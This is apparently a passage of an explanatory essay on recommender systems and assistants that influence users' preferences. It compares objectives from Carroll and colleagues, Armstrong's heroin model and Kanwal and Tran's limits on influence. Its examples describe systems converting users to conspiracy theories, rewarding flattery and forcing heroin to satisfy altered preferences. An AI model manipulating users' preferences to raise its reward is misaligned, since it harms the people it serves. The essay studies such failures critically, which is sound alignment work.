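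The obvious remedy is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts unconverted, the feed leaves him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow loses interest and asks it to stop, it will convert him back, because he would have wanted that at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him about his preferences again from time to time may not help, because a converted Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is.

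Lock-in could happen with a therapy chatbot if its developers learn a client's preferences once and then train it to satisfy them over many conversations. If the client approves of an unhealthy way of thinking at the start, the chatbot will encourage it, even if he would later have questioned it.

An assistant that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can even lead the person to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of the poet. In their version, Derek longs to be a poet but isn't pursuing it, and his assistant could motivate him to do so. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score every further step at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep urging him to remain one, even though he hates it.

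### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. The table assumes that Bob starts unconverted.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Converted if the system plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converted, even if there is only one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
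| Initial | The person's at the start | Left alone | Locks in whatever he started with, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Left alone | Can't help people improve on the course they were already on, and makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Left alone | Usually permits only inaction |
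| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Keeps Bob converted if he starts that way, offers clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set chosen | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still change people |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have, each with a veto | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

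The usual way of training chat assistants on people's ratings resembles the final objective, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. This helps explain why flattery scores well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons rest on simplified versions of the real methods.

Changing how far ahead a system plans prevents some kinds of harmful influence and encourages others. A system with the myopic objective won't convert Bob, because converting him doesn't increase its reward within two steps. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and makes people distrust the feed later. A system that looks further ahead can take that distrust into account.

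Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. The system may do only what every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, it picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The test extends one that Pettigrew suggested for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had argued that a nudge is legitimate if the person thinks afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce that approval, and required the person to approve both before and after the nudge.

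Bob's case shows why this test often ends in inaction. Unconverted Bob vetoes any plan that includes conspiracy theories, so the feed can only leave him alone. Alice's earlier self would veto an assistant that orders fast food, so the assistant would decline to order it. But Alice could then order the burger herself, as if she had no assistant, so doing nothing favours her current self.

ParetoUD does sometimes allow a system to act. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so he drinks the two he originally wanted. ParetoUD recommends this, and Carroll and colleagues find it hard to judge whether it should.

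They also give a reason to doubt that any general rule will work. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores them at 100 and −100. Bob's figures are the same. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat them the same way. Any reason to treat them differently has to come from outside the model, such as a judgement that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories aren't.

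### The machine that forces heroin on people

Bob's feed takes into account that it can change him. By contrast, Stuart Armstrong, who later proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what an irrational person wants, described a machine that changes people but treats their preferences as fixed. In his *Heroin model*, the machine can either force heroin on a man or leave him alone. The man then responds in one of five ways, from desperately seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. If the machine forces heroin on him, he will desperately seek more. If it doesn't, he will make a moderate effort to avoid the drug.

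The machine assumes that the person is rational. The preferences he might have include simple ones, such as liking heroin, and compound ones, such as liking heroin if the machine forces it on him and disliking it otherwise. At first the machine assigns simple preferences a higher probability and has some imprecise information that people consider heroin bad, so it does not force heroin on him.

Then the machine learns exactly how he would react in each case. If he is rational, only one of the preferences it considers fits both reactions: he strongly wants heroin if the machine forces it on him, and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Suppose the machine counts satisfying a strong preference as 2 and a mild one as 1. Forcing heroin on him is worth 2 and leaving him alone is worth 1, so the machine forces it on him.

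The machine now predicts the man's behaviour perfectly, and this has made its own behaviour worse. Observing him for longer won't correct it, because some compound preference will fit anything he does. Armstrong attributes this to the injection overwriting what the man wanted, so that his behaviour afterwards is no evidence of what he wanted before. The machine would have to assume this from the start. As it stands, it models the man as having always had the preference it is serving.

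A commenter objected that the man's behaviour doesn't support the machine's conclusion either. Suppose the compound preference valued every outcome that follows a forced injection at 1,000 less. He would still seek heroin desperately after an injection, because all his options would lose the same amount and the best one would stay the best. But forcing heroin on him would now be worth −998, while leaving him alone would still be worth 1. He never chooses whether the machine injects him, so his behaviour can't distinguish the two versions of the preference. Which version the machine adopts depends on the assumptions it started with.

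The commenter suggested checking whether the man tries to cause or prevent the injection. If he does neither, the machine should treat the two situations as equally good for him and would have no reason to inject him.

Armstrong agreed that the machine needs a common scale for the two situations. In his original version, the machine estimated the size of the reward from how hard the man pursued it, so desperate seeking implied a large reward. The commenter replied that desperation could equally be a sign that going without heroin had become terrible, and Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. He still maintained that replacing someone's wishes about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin makes that person easier to satisfy. The commenter thought it might make the person harder to satisfy, since an addict could demand twice as much heroin as the machine can supply.

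The objection defeats the claim that the machine must force heroin on the man, but it isn't very reassuring, because a designer must still choose a common scale for the two situations, and the man's choices can't show whether that scale is right. A feed that counts each click as 1 and everything else as 0, whatever state the user is in, already uses such a scale.

Bob's figures have the same weakness. If both of converted Bob's scores were 200 lower, he would still prefer conspiracy theories by the same margin and make the same choices. But each step after his conversion would score −100 instead of 100, so a feed with the real-time objective would not convert him. The final objective has this problem too, because it also lets the system choose which version of Bob does the scoring. The other six objectives don't, because under them the system can't raise its total just by replacing a version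 of Bob who gives low scores with one who gives high scores.

A defender of the real-time objective could reply to Carroll and colleagues that, if the figures are right, converting Bob is best because the later gains outweigh his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes a person's scores at different times can be compared and added up, which philosophers dispute. Letting unconverted Bob object more strongly isn't enough either. If he can raise his penalty to prevent the conversion, converted Bob can raise his reward to ensure it, and neither has a reason to stop.

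### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose limits on that influence. They criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They also separate a person's preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. Alice's craving and her instruction could then both express her preferences at the same time. Carroll and colleagues' single cognitive state doesn't represent this directly.

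In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being but may not:

- increase the conflict between her layers of preference beyond a set amount
- produce a result that she would strongly reject when she looks back on it
- move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone
- make her factual beliefs less accurate

When it is unsure what she wants, it should also keep her options open.

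The limit on false beliefs could distinguish Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories would probably make his beliefs less accurate and exercise wouldn't make hers less accurate. The scores leave out this kind of outside information. Requiring that people approve in retrospect would not protect Bob by itself, because he is delighted after his conversion. He needs the limits on false beliefs and on how far the system may change him.

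Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and without it. One limit caps this distance at every step, and another caps the total over all steps. The first restricts how far the system can move her preferences, however slowly it does so, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The second counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutor gives a student a love of chess that puts her preferences 0.1 units from where they would have been, and the total allowed is 2, she will reach the limit in 20 steps even if the tutor has no further effect on her.

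They leave open how large these limits should be, how to measure preferences and what to compare them with. For a tutoring system, they suggest comparing the student with someone who has a human tutor. They acknowledge that it would be a mistake to compare an addict with what he would have become without any intervention, because the system may have to intervene to restore his control over his life. Carroll and colleagues have a similar difficulty in defining "doing nothing". Different researchers have compared the effects of a social media feed with those of a chronological feed, random posts or no platform at all.

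Alice's instruction is a preference about how her later preferences should affect the assistant. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such a preference only indirectly, through the scores she gives to the assistant's actions. Kanwal and Tran allow for limits on influence, but in their framework the designers set them. A gambler who registers with Gamstop chooses the length of his own exclusion. When Alice first tells her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, the assistant could likewise ask her how long the rule should last and what she would have to do to cancel it.
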